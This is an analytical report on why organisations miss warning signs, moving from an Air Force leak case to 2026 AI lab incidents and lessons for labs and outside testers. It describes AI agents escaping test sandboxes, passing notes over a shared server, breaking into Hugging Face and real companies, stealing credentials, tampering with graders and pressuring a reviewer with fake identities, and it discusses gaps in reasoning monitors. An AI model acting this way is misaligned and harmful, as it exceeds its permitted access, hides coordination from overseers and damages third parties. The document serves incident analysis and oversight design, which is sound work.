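The Air Force inspector general's report, dated August 2023, found two separate failures, the first of which was excessive access. According to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023), Teixeira needed to get into a top-secret network to do his job, and people in the unit confused this with a need to read what was on it. The unit had also given its technicians weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. Feynman did much the same at Los Alamos, with excellent results, but the inspector general thought the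 Cape Cod briefings revealed more than the technicians needed and made people less likely to question someone's interest in secrets.

The second failure was in reporting. Members of the unit knew between them of as many as four suspicious incidents.

| Date | What someone in the unit noticed |
| --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Teixeira was looking at intelligence unrelated to his work |
| September 2022 | He took notes on classified material and seemed to pocket them |
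| October 2022 | He asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing, after an order to stop taking notes |
| January 2023 | He was again reading intelligence he did not need |

Some people knew of only one incident, so this was partly a distributed anomaly. But a few knew more and deliberately didn't report all of it, because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspector general thought that if any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended months earlier.

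This doesn't fit neatly into any of the four causes of a missed warning. The rules required them to report, they had monitored him and partly connected the signs, and they understood well enough that something was wrong, but they didn't escalate it. A lab could have the same trouble if staff expect any report to end a colleague's career or stop a project for weeks, so it helps to have a mild first response, such as quietly checking what someone has been reading.

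The Air Force disciplined 15 people, relieved the wing's commander, and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The Pentagon ordered tighter checks on who was using top-secret material and why. Punishing supervisors should make others take reporting more seriously, but it could also discourage them from writing down what they notice.

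### How often wide access leads to a mass leak

Manning's case allows a rough check on the earlier assumption that each reader has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year. If half a million people had access to the cables for about four years, that is two million reader-years. A 0.5 percent rate would have produced 10,000 leaks, but only one mass leak is known. Most of those people probably never opened the database, and a foreign spy could have copied it undetected, so the true rate might be many times higher than one in two million. For leaks on this scale, it is still likely to be well below 0.5 percent.

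That matters for the comparison between four integrators and 200 readers. The table keeps the other assumptions from that example, including a cost of $500 million per leak.

| Yearly chance that one reader leaks | Net result, four integrators | Net result, 200 readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $10 million gain | $290 million loss |
| 0.05% | $19 million gain | $23 million loss |
| 0.005% | $20 million gain | $20 million gain |

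The four integrators do better than wide access unless the risk of a leak falls to about one in 20,000 per reader. AI lab staff may be more tempting targets than the average soldier, because a competitor would pay a great deal for what they know. But a lab that logs access and limits downloads could make leaks both less likely and less harmful, which would make wide access look much better.

### What a company could copy

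A lab of a few thousand people has some advantages over the government. It has one chief executive and mostly compatible computer systems, and it doesn't have to wait for another agency to clear its staff. But it can't send a leaker to prison by itself, and its background checks are weaker than those for a top-secret clearance.

| Mechanism | What a lab could copy | What depends on law, clearances or size |
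| --- | --- | --- |
| National Counterterrorism Center | A few integrators who can read every team's records | A mandate that only Congress can repeal |
| Joint duty | Exchanges of several months between security and alignment teams | A promotion rule that covers a whole profession |
| Tearlines | Warnings that leave out codenames and training methods | Very little |
| Directive 501 | An index of tests and incidents, with an owner for each record and someone to settle disputes | Clearances that let an owner trust a stranger |
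| Shared analyst tools | Common workspaces, which most labs already have | Separate networks for each level of secrecy |
| Fusion centers | One office to receive and check outside reports | Thousands of local police forces |

Tearlines and the index look like the best places to start, more because they are easy to try and reverse than because anyone has shown they work. A security engineer could write "a model under test tried to use an employee's login on Tuesday; check your records" in a minute, without revealing which model it was. The index would take more effort, but a lab could begin with incident reports and add test results later.

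Rotations would probably help less than in government, because people in the AI industry change jobs often, and requiring a rotation for promotion matters little to someone who expects to leave in two years. Fusion centers are the least applicable to labs, because they exist to connect the many police forces in the United States, and a lab's nearest equivalent is its dealings with outside testers.

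A company could set up or abolish a team of integrators more easily than a government could. Congress wrote the information-sharing program manager into law, and the post still stood empty for years. At a lab, the chief executive could eliminate the equivalent job alone, unless the board had to approve.

A company could also test the whole arrangement, which the government seems rarely to have done. It could plant harmless false signs of a rogue agent in the records of four teams, tell only a board member and one or two security staff, and time how long it takes someone to connect the signs. A few such exercises a year would give the company better evidence about its integrators than the public has about most of these reforms.

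## Warning signs that separate teams held inside AI labs

OpenAI staff saw AI agents breaking the rules of their test environment in May, June and early July 2026, but nobody put these sightings together in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has published a detailed account of the attack. Two earlier postmortems, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, describe smaller failures in 2025. In all three accounts, the company was explaining its own mistakes, so they are better evidence of what staff saw than of why staff acted as they did.

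### What OpenAI's staff saw

The main source is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, 2026. The agents it describes worked in separate sandboxes, some in training and some taking tests. OpenAI had cut many of them off from the internet and meant most of them to work alone, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. In May they began leaving notes for each other on that server. They also found ways to reach the internet through it. Many of the later events happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws.

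| Date (2026) | Sign | Who saw it | What they decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team that OpenAI doesn't name | Not disclosed |
| June 27 | An alert about agents probing the network, which led to the message board | Security responders | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
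| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the shared server | Incident responders | Took the server offline, then rebuilt it with tighter controls |
| July 7 | None reported | Not disclosed | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team | Hugging Face contained the attack, while OpenAI's tests went on |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI staff | Asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data |
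| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI's security team | Began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Both companies | Concluded that they were probably investigating the same event |

The break-in came about 46 days after the May sighting, 14 days after the June alert and 6 days after responders found the compromised server.

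OpenAI discloses very little about the May sighting. It doesn't say whom the team told, or whether anyone considered stopping the work.

More is known about June 27, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones are open. In a hacking test, a port sweep is weak evidence of a problem, because the agents are supposed to look for ways in. But the responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared server both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. That is much harder to explain as normal test behavior, and the responders still let the run continue.

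By July 4 the agents had overloaded the server until it stopped working. The responders who investigated the next day handled it competently as a security problem. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and told the server software's developer about the flaw. Yet OpenAI writes that the message board's existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The leaders evidently knew that agents had compromised the server, but they did not know about the message board, which responders had found eight days earlier.

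The repair also removed the most visible evidence. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account from the same day, notes that rebuilding the server cleared the message board, though the company had kept a copy of the old storage. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart and soon built a new board. The model mainly responsible had been trained while the old board was running, so fixing the server could not undo everything the model might have learned from it.

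By July 6, someone with all the records could probably have worked out that the agents' note-passing was unlikely to be a quirk of one test. The May sighting seems to have come from training runs, and the June one came from a hacking test. A security engineer who saw only the broken server would naturally repair it, while an alignment researcher who also knew about May might have asked what the models were learning. Even someone with all the records would have had good grounds for suspicion in July, but no proof. OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack, by going back through training records, that agents had learned in training to use improvised channels.

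### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have suspected that their own company was the attacker.

The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own network, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. It had also found, in its own investigation, the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name or whether it knew the server was OpenAI's.

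In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is generous, since the alert came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realize the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack.

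By July 17 it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but a better guess about who was responsible would still have helped OpenAI. Its agents kept running, and on July 19 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If somebody who knew about the sightings in May and June had read Hugging Face's announcement and asked whether OpenAI's agents had done it, the company might have paused the tests two days earlier.

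### Why the tests continued

Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that its information tenting, or any other secrecy rule, stopped anyone from passing on a warning. The responders in June could see enough to find the message board, and those in July could see enough to find the compromised server. The May sighting is harder to judge because only a small number of employees used the research model that later drove the attack, and the unnamed team may have been unsure whom it could tell. No public evidence shows whether it was.

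Unclear responsibility explains more. OpenAI had separate plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and now admits that agents' behavior doesn't always fit either category. The responders on June 27 treated the message board as a detail of a security alert. Apparently it was nobody's job to take that detail to the alignment team and ask whether similar things were happening elsewhere.

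The June decision also looks like a misreading, perhaps partly because escapes had become familiar. An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Familiarity similarly led NASA's engineers to accept damaged O-rings.

After the tests resumed, the main problem was a lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checked models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for signs of misbehavior. It ran this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation run on a separate system that isn't monitored by default, and that the tests generate so much data that employees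 sometimes struggle to keep up.

Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the lack of extra monitoring "nothing short of negligence", since the security team knew that agents had been exploiting the server. Williams relied on OpenAI's report and had no inside knowledge. Still, his criticism is hard to answer for the days after July 5, because OpenAI had clear evidence by then of what the agents could do and restarted the tests two days later.

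Another warning doesn't fit any of the four causes. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article that ran in Business Standard, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the attack to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new precautions followed. The Times saw the messages, so its account doesn't rely only on the employees' memories. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

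The employees had identified the gap that mattered in July, though they were not reporting a particular agent. Their warning reached people with the authority to act, who apparently put the schedule first. A team of integrators would not have changed that decision unless it could have stopped the tests itself.

It is hard to conclude much more from the public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report omits the employees' reasoning, which one would need to tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions a 91-page outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research, but that analysis covers July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation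 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. More may come out in court or through investigations. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge the responders fairly. OpenAI has not disclosed how many other strange alerts they handled in June, and if there were hundreds, this one would have been easier to dismiss. The company seems unsure how harshly to judge its staff. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter account that they "should have".

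Responders had already stopped the tests by July, so it seems fair to say the pause should have lasted a few more days while someone asked what else the agents had been doing.

### OpenAI's remedies

In August OpenAI announced changes to its security, monitoring, model training and incident response. The table lists the changes most relevant to the missed warnings.

| Remedy | What it might have changed | Status in August 2026 |
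| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that reads agents' reasoning during training and tests | The lack of monitoring after July 7 | Required when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| The same basic network and account monitoring across all research systems | Gaps between systems | Under way |
| Severity levels that determine when staff must escalate | The June 27 decision to continue | In development |
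| A pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | The June 27 decision and the slow stop on July 19 | In place for the most severe alerts |
| A list of teams that must join each response | The message board that leaders didn't know about | Planned |
| Named decision rights for stopping and restarting runs | The July 7 restart | Planned |
| Tools that halt every test of a given type | The slow stop on July 19 | In development |

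The events of July 19 give a rough idea of how much the 30-minute rule could help. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents reached the secrets. In practice, the pause would probably have come later, because responders did not know at first that the activity came from ExploitGym and would have had to pause everything to stop it.

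The rule might also have changed what happened on June 27, when responders confirmed that the activity was real. Under the new rule, staff must pause a run after a real violation of a critical security boundary, even if they think the violation is harmless. But OpenAI applies the rule only to its most severe alerts, and a port sweep during a hacking test might not count as one. If OpenAI sets the threshold for those alerts too low, staff will often have to pause harmless runs at night and will soon want the rule changed.

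OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That warning would have been very useful, but the claim is based on replaying an event OpenAI had already studied. For its investigation, the company had also adjusted its monitoring methods to recognize the behaviors in this incident, and it isn't clear how much of that adjustment went into the current monitors. They may do worse on a danger that looks different. Acting on what staff saw in May or June could have given OpenAI weeks of warning instead of a day.

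OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI therefore had the technique and some evidence for it seven months before the attack, but had not extended this monitoring to the tests where agents were trying hardest to break things.

The technique also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. The agents in this incident were very open in their reasoning, even when they tried to fool the software that graded them, and OpenAI found no case in which their tampering altered the logs that its monitors read. Later models may be less open. Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, mention that monitors have become less able to follow the reasoning of Astra-class models, and Korbak had been working on the cause. If this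 decline continues, OpenAI's most important remedy will become less effective as its models become more capable.

There is little evidence so far on whether the changes work. OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents in September, which could mean that its agents were still misbehaving or that the company had become better at noticing. On November 2, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would help test its defenses, but there are no results yet. The test will probably reveal more about whether an attacker can get in than about whether a security engineer who sees something odd calls the alignment team. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many alerts have led to pauses, how long the pauses took, or how often staff judged a real problem to be a false alarm.

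### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

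OpenAI described its mistakes in releasing a new version of its model in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model had done well in standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who got the new version with those of users who didn't. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to their impressions and released the new version.

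No rule stopped the testers from raising concerns, and the people deciding on the release knew about their unease. They gave it too little weight, partly because the testers had not identified the danger. The testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody had explicitly reported sycophancy.

The information needed to identify the model's sycophancy existed within OpenAI. The company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Someone who knew about the new reward, the research and the testers' complaints about tone might well have guessed what was wrong, but the release checks included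 no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed it.

OpenAI thought that each of the training changes had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Reviewing the changes one at a time would not have caught this.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a release over behavior problems even when the metrics looked good. These promises were sensible, but they covered only public releases. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack a year later was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a stricter release review would not have covered it.

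### Anthropic's privacy controls

Anthropic's account of a 2025 fault is the clearest example of confidentiality itself slowing a diagnosis. In August and early September that year, some users complained that Claude, its AI model, was giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third disrupted how the model picked its next word.

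Anthropic's privacy and security controls limited how and when engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback. The engineers were looking for the problem and knew what kind of record would help, but the company acknowledged that these controls kept them from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic didn't estimate how much time this added, and it gave other reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so the complaints seemed random.

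Unrestricted access might have helped less than one would expect. When the routing bug began on August 5, it affected about 0.8% of requests to one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4. An engineer who read 100 of that model's requests at random would have had about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of finding even one misrouted request, and the answer to it might have looked normal. The engineers needed access to the conversations people were complaining about. A lab can provide that without opening every conversation, for example by asking the user's permission.

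The most useful clue may have been the timing of user complaints, which was not private. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which sent many more of them to the wrong servers. At the worst point, two days later, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. It could have compared the dates of complaints with its list of recent changes without reading any conversations, much as investigators matched Aldrich Ames's deposits with his meetings. The answer would not have been obvious, though, because Anthropic had made other changes that week.

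Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the systems its customers use, and build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. It did not propose simply giving engineers access to more conversations. That seems reasonable for bugs that made Claude worse at its job. If the complaints had been about Claude helping people build weapons, a delay of several weeks would have been much harder to defend.

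### Sorting the three cases

| Case | A rule forbade sharing | Nobody assigned to join the signs | Signs misread | Nobody monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | No evidence of this, though little is public about May | Leaders did not know about the message board responders had found | On-call staff let the June test continue | Reasoning monitors did not cover the tests |
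| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No evidence of this | Research on related problems was not part of the release process | Good numbers outweighed testers' unease | No release test for sycophancy |
| Claude's worse answers, 2025 | Privacy controls limited access to conversations | Complaints were not matched with recent changes | Early complaints looked like normal variation | Tests were too coarse to detect the decline |

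Only Anthropic's case clearly fits the rules column, though the rule protected users' privacy rather than the company's secrets. The other three columns apply at least partly to every case, so no case has a single cause. None of the columns covers the executives' decision to put the schedule ahead of their employees' warning.

Three cases are too few to estimate how often secrecy rules hide a danger, and they may make such rules look safer than they are, because labs choose which failures to write about. A lab might have to reveal a secret project to explain that its compartment had hidden a warning. The lab also might not know that this had happened, since a compartment that works as intended can prevent anyone from seeing both halves of the evidence.

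## Faults between labs and their outside testers

When a lab's own teams miss a warning, the chief executive can decide whose job it was to catch it, but this is harder when one organization supplies the model and another builds the machines it is tested on. In 2026, models from four labs broke into real organizations' systems during tests run by Irregular, a company that measures AI models' hacking ability before they are released. The test machines had internet access, although at least two of the labs had told their models they didn't.

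### An open connection that nobody checked

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false until late July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then Claude models had gained access to three organizations' real systems. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

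Anthropic had switched off the filters that stop its released models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. That made the test environment the main barrier between the models and the outside world. Anthropic acknowledged "largely relying on a single layer of defense" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration". A misconfiguration of Irregular's machines would be mostly Irregular's mistake, whereas in a misunderstanding each company may have done exactly what it thought they had agreed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, whose account gives some support to the misunderstanding explanation. This person said the tests typically had internet access and that the labs and Irregular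 had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular maintains that the access was unintentional.

Reading transcripts would have been a slow way to find the problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July were part of the three incidents. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would still have had about a 53% chance of missing them all. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the trouble also usually started late in a test, after hundreds of steps, and hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design.

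The open connection would have been much easier to find than the attacks, since anyone could have discovered it in a minute by trying to load a public web page from an affected machine. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking internet access before the tests would have helped, and that both companies could have examined their logs more thoroughly. Neither company's account suggests that a secrecy rule prevented these checks. Each company apparently relied on the other, or on the written description of the test.

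### One fault, four labs

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and says the disclosure prompted it. It stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the three affected organizations. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

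On July 29 Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4. Anthropic's message may have led Irregular to the OpenAI case, since Irregular writes that it contained the problem after working with one of its customers. But Irregular has not published a timeline, and it could also have started searching its logs after the Hugging Face news, as Anthropic did.

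Meta's incident and Google's three have the same origin. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that Google's incidents involved the same security issues as the other labs'.

| Lab | Known incidents in Irregular's tests | When they happened | When the public learned of them |
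| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 4 | The earliest in January 2026 | July 30 (three) and September 9 (one) |
| OpenAI | 1 | Not disclosed | August 4 |
| Meta | 1 | Not disclosed | August 5 |
| Google | 3 | May 2026 | September 18 |

Irregular argued in August that the cases disclosed by then were "not materially separate incidents", because they came from a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The unlucky company name probably belonged to one scenario, which models from several labs encountered, while the open connection affected more scenarios.

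Only Irregular could have seen the pattern, because it was testing competing labs' models in the same environment, while each lab had at most its own models' records. Irregular presumably owed each lab confidentiality, but it could have warned every customer about a fault in its own machines without revealing anything about another lab's model. It seems to have done this fairly promptly once it knew, since it says it notified all the relevant labs in late July, but it didn't know about the fault for the first six months or so.

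The public, including other organizations that run similar tests, found out much more slowly. Irregular wrote in August that it had held back its account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but Google had not yet commented. Google had known about the incidents since the end of July but felt that they didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal reported them, seven weeks after Anthropic's first announcement. Google's silence probably did little practical harm because the other labs' disclosures had already made the basic fault public, but the same decision could have left everyone else exposed if Google had been the first to find the fault.

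### What Anthropic found when it gathered its records

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's July review missed an incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR. It was in a set of runs that also had internet access but that the review had overlooked.

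Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The January incident is a good argument for gathering records before deciding which ones matter. In July, Anthropic concentrated on runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the original problem was that the company was wrong about which machines were online. It also relied on an AI agent for the search, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Preparing the records for an outsider revealed what the search had missed.

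The bigger search is weaker evidence for collecting everything. It covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first and found no new serious incidents, so its main benefit was reassurance. The strength of that reassurance depends on how well Claude detects incidents in transcripts. The search did find the four known incidents again, which was a useful check, but they may have been easier to spot than any that remain. Anthropic also found that one kind of chain-of-thought monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the harm as unreal.

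Software did the sorting, so people presumably had to look at only a small fraction of the records, which limits the security risk of gathering so many in one place. But Anthropic couldn't have found Google's incidents by searching any number of its own transcripts.

Before July, Anthropic had built monitoring for the agents its employees use internally. It admitted on August 31 that this work had not covered evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The tests at Irregular used a model without its usual filters, ran on another company's machines and received very little monitoring from the lab, so they probably needed more attention than the employees' coding agents did.

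### Anthropic's second look at its models

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to treat the systems they found as part of the exercise. On that view, sealing the test environment would fix nearly all of the problem.

In September Anthropic retracted much of this. It concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to risk harm to finish a task). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them.

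The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognize a real system, so the model could apparently recognize the signs when it had no task to finish.

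Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realized that its target was real. Anthropic initially found this encouraging, but in most reruns the same model kept attacking.

According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that Google did not consider the behavior misalignment. Google may be right, but Anthropic's experience suggests that one run in which a model stops is not enough to tell whether it is.

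The revised view also changes how the blame divides. If the only fault was an open connection, a lab can leave the repair to its contractor. If the model was also too willing to attack real systems, the lab has to fix that itself and, until it does, should warn everyone who tests the model.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. From July 25, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times using seven models with the developers' filters disabled. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in which agents went beyond the limits of the test and onto the live internet. The table combines AISI's figures with those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

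| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching these tests as they ran.

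In one run, OpenAI's model reused an access credential that another lab's agent had left where anyone could find it. The other agent was presumably Mythos 5, since Anthropic's model took all the other unsanctioned actions. AISI also found that one agent had left accounts and files that later agents used, and had posted public messages offering to work with others.

This is a distributed anomaly across two competing companies. From their own models' records, Anthropic could have seen only an agent carelessly leaving a credential in public, and OpenAI only an agent picking one up from somewhere. Only the institute had both pieces of evidence, which together showed that one company's agent could continue what another's had started. A lab that tests only its own models would not discover this, however much access it gave its reviewers.

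AISI notified OpenAI on August 3, six days after the alert. That delay seems reasonable for an investigation of 122 runs, but it would have been long if OpenAI had been running the same model under similar conditions elsewhere.

A warning from Anthropic to AISI might have been more valuable. By July 24 Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems after getting online by accident. The next day AISI started testing the same model with the internet deliberately open. Neither organization's first public account of its incident mentions any warning from Anthropic to AISI. Anthropic had only just found the incidents and didn't tell Irregular until July 27, so the delay is understandable. But AISI admits that it had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. News of the Mythos 5 incident would have given it a good reason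 to reconsider.

AISI accepted responsibility for its choices, and it had made several mistakes of its own. Some prompts gave the agents the false impression that they could not solve the task within the rules. AISI also gave the agents no specific instructions on how they could use the internet. It explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, so it was relying partly on Anthropic's training. Anthropic was in turn relying on AISI to contain the models, which it considered enough to make running them without filters safe.

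### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It has since asked every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally. OpenAI, AISI and Irregular announced their own plans. Some of these changes settle who is responsible for what, while others only make it harder for a model to escape.

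| Rule or plan | Proposed by | Does it settle who is responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sealed environment with no internet access by default | Anthropic | No, it only tightens isolation |
| Having the model try to escape under supervision before the test | Anthropic | No, it only tests isolation |
| Confirming that the task is solvable | Anthropic, AISI | No, but it gives the model less reason to look elsewhere |
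| Verifying the network settings before every evaluation | Anthropic | Partly, but testers may be checking their own work |
| Stating which systems and actions are off limits | Anthropic | Partly, since someone has to decide what the limits are |
| Live monitoring that alerts a person and ends the run | Anthropic, AISI | Partly, since the tester has to watch |
| Justifying each decision to allow internet access | AISI | Partly, if a named person has to approve it |
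| Agreeing on and documenting each test's setup with the customer | Irregular | Yes |
| Clear processes for reporting and escalating incidents | OpenAI | Yes, if they say who must tell whom |

Isolation would have prevented the Irregular incidents, as Anthropic points out. But the labs already believed the tests were isolated, so a rule requiring isolation doesn't add much by itself. The requirement to verify the settings is more useful, and it would be stronger if the lab did part of the checking. Since testers normally reach a model through the lab's API, the lab could refuse to start a test until its own staff had confirmed from inside the tester's machines that the internet was unreachable.

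Irregular argues that strict isolation can make tests less realistic because real attackers use the internet, so a lab may underestimate what its model could do in the wrong hands. AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default, but it is building finer controls so that it can still allow some. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its limits. The division of responsibility matters even more in those tests, because the connection is deliberately open and only monitoring can show whether the model is misusing it.

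The rule on live monitoring sensibly covers network activity as well as the model's reasoning. In a test that should be offline, software can flag any outside connection without judging whether the model sincerely thinks it is in a simulation. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviors in its incidents, though the company already knew what to look for.

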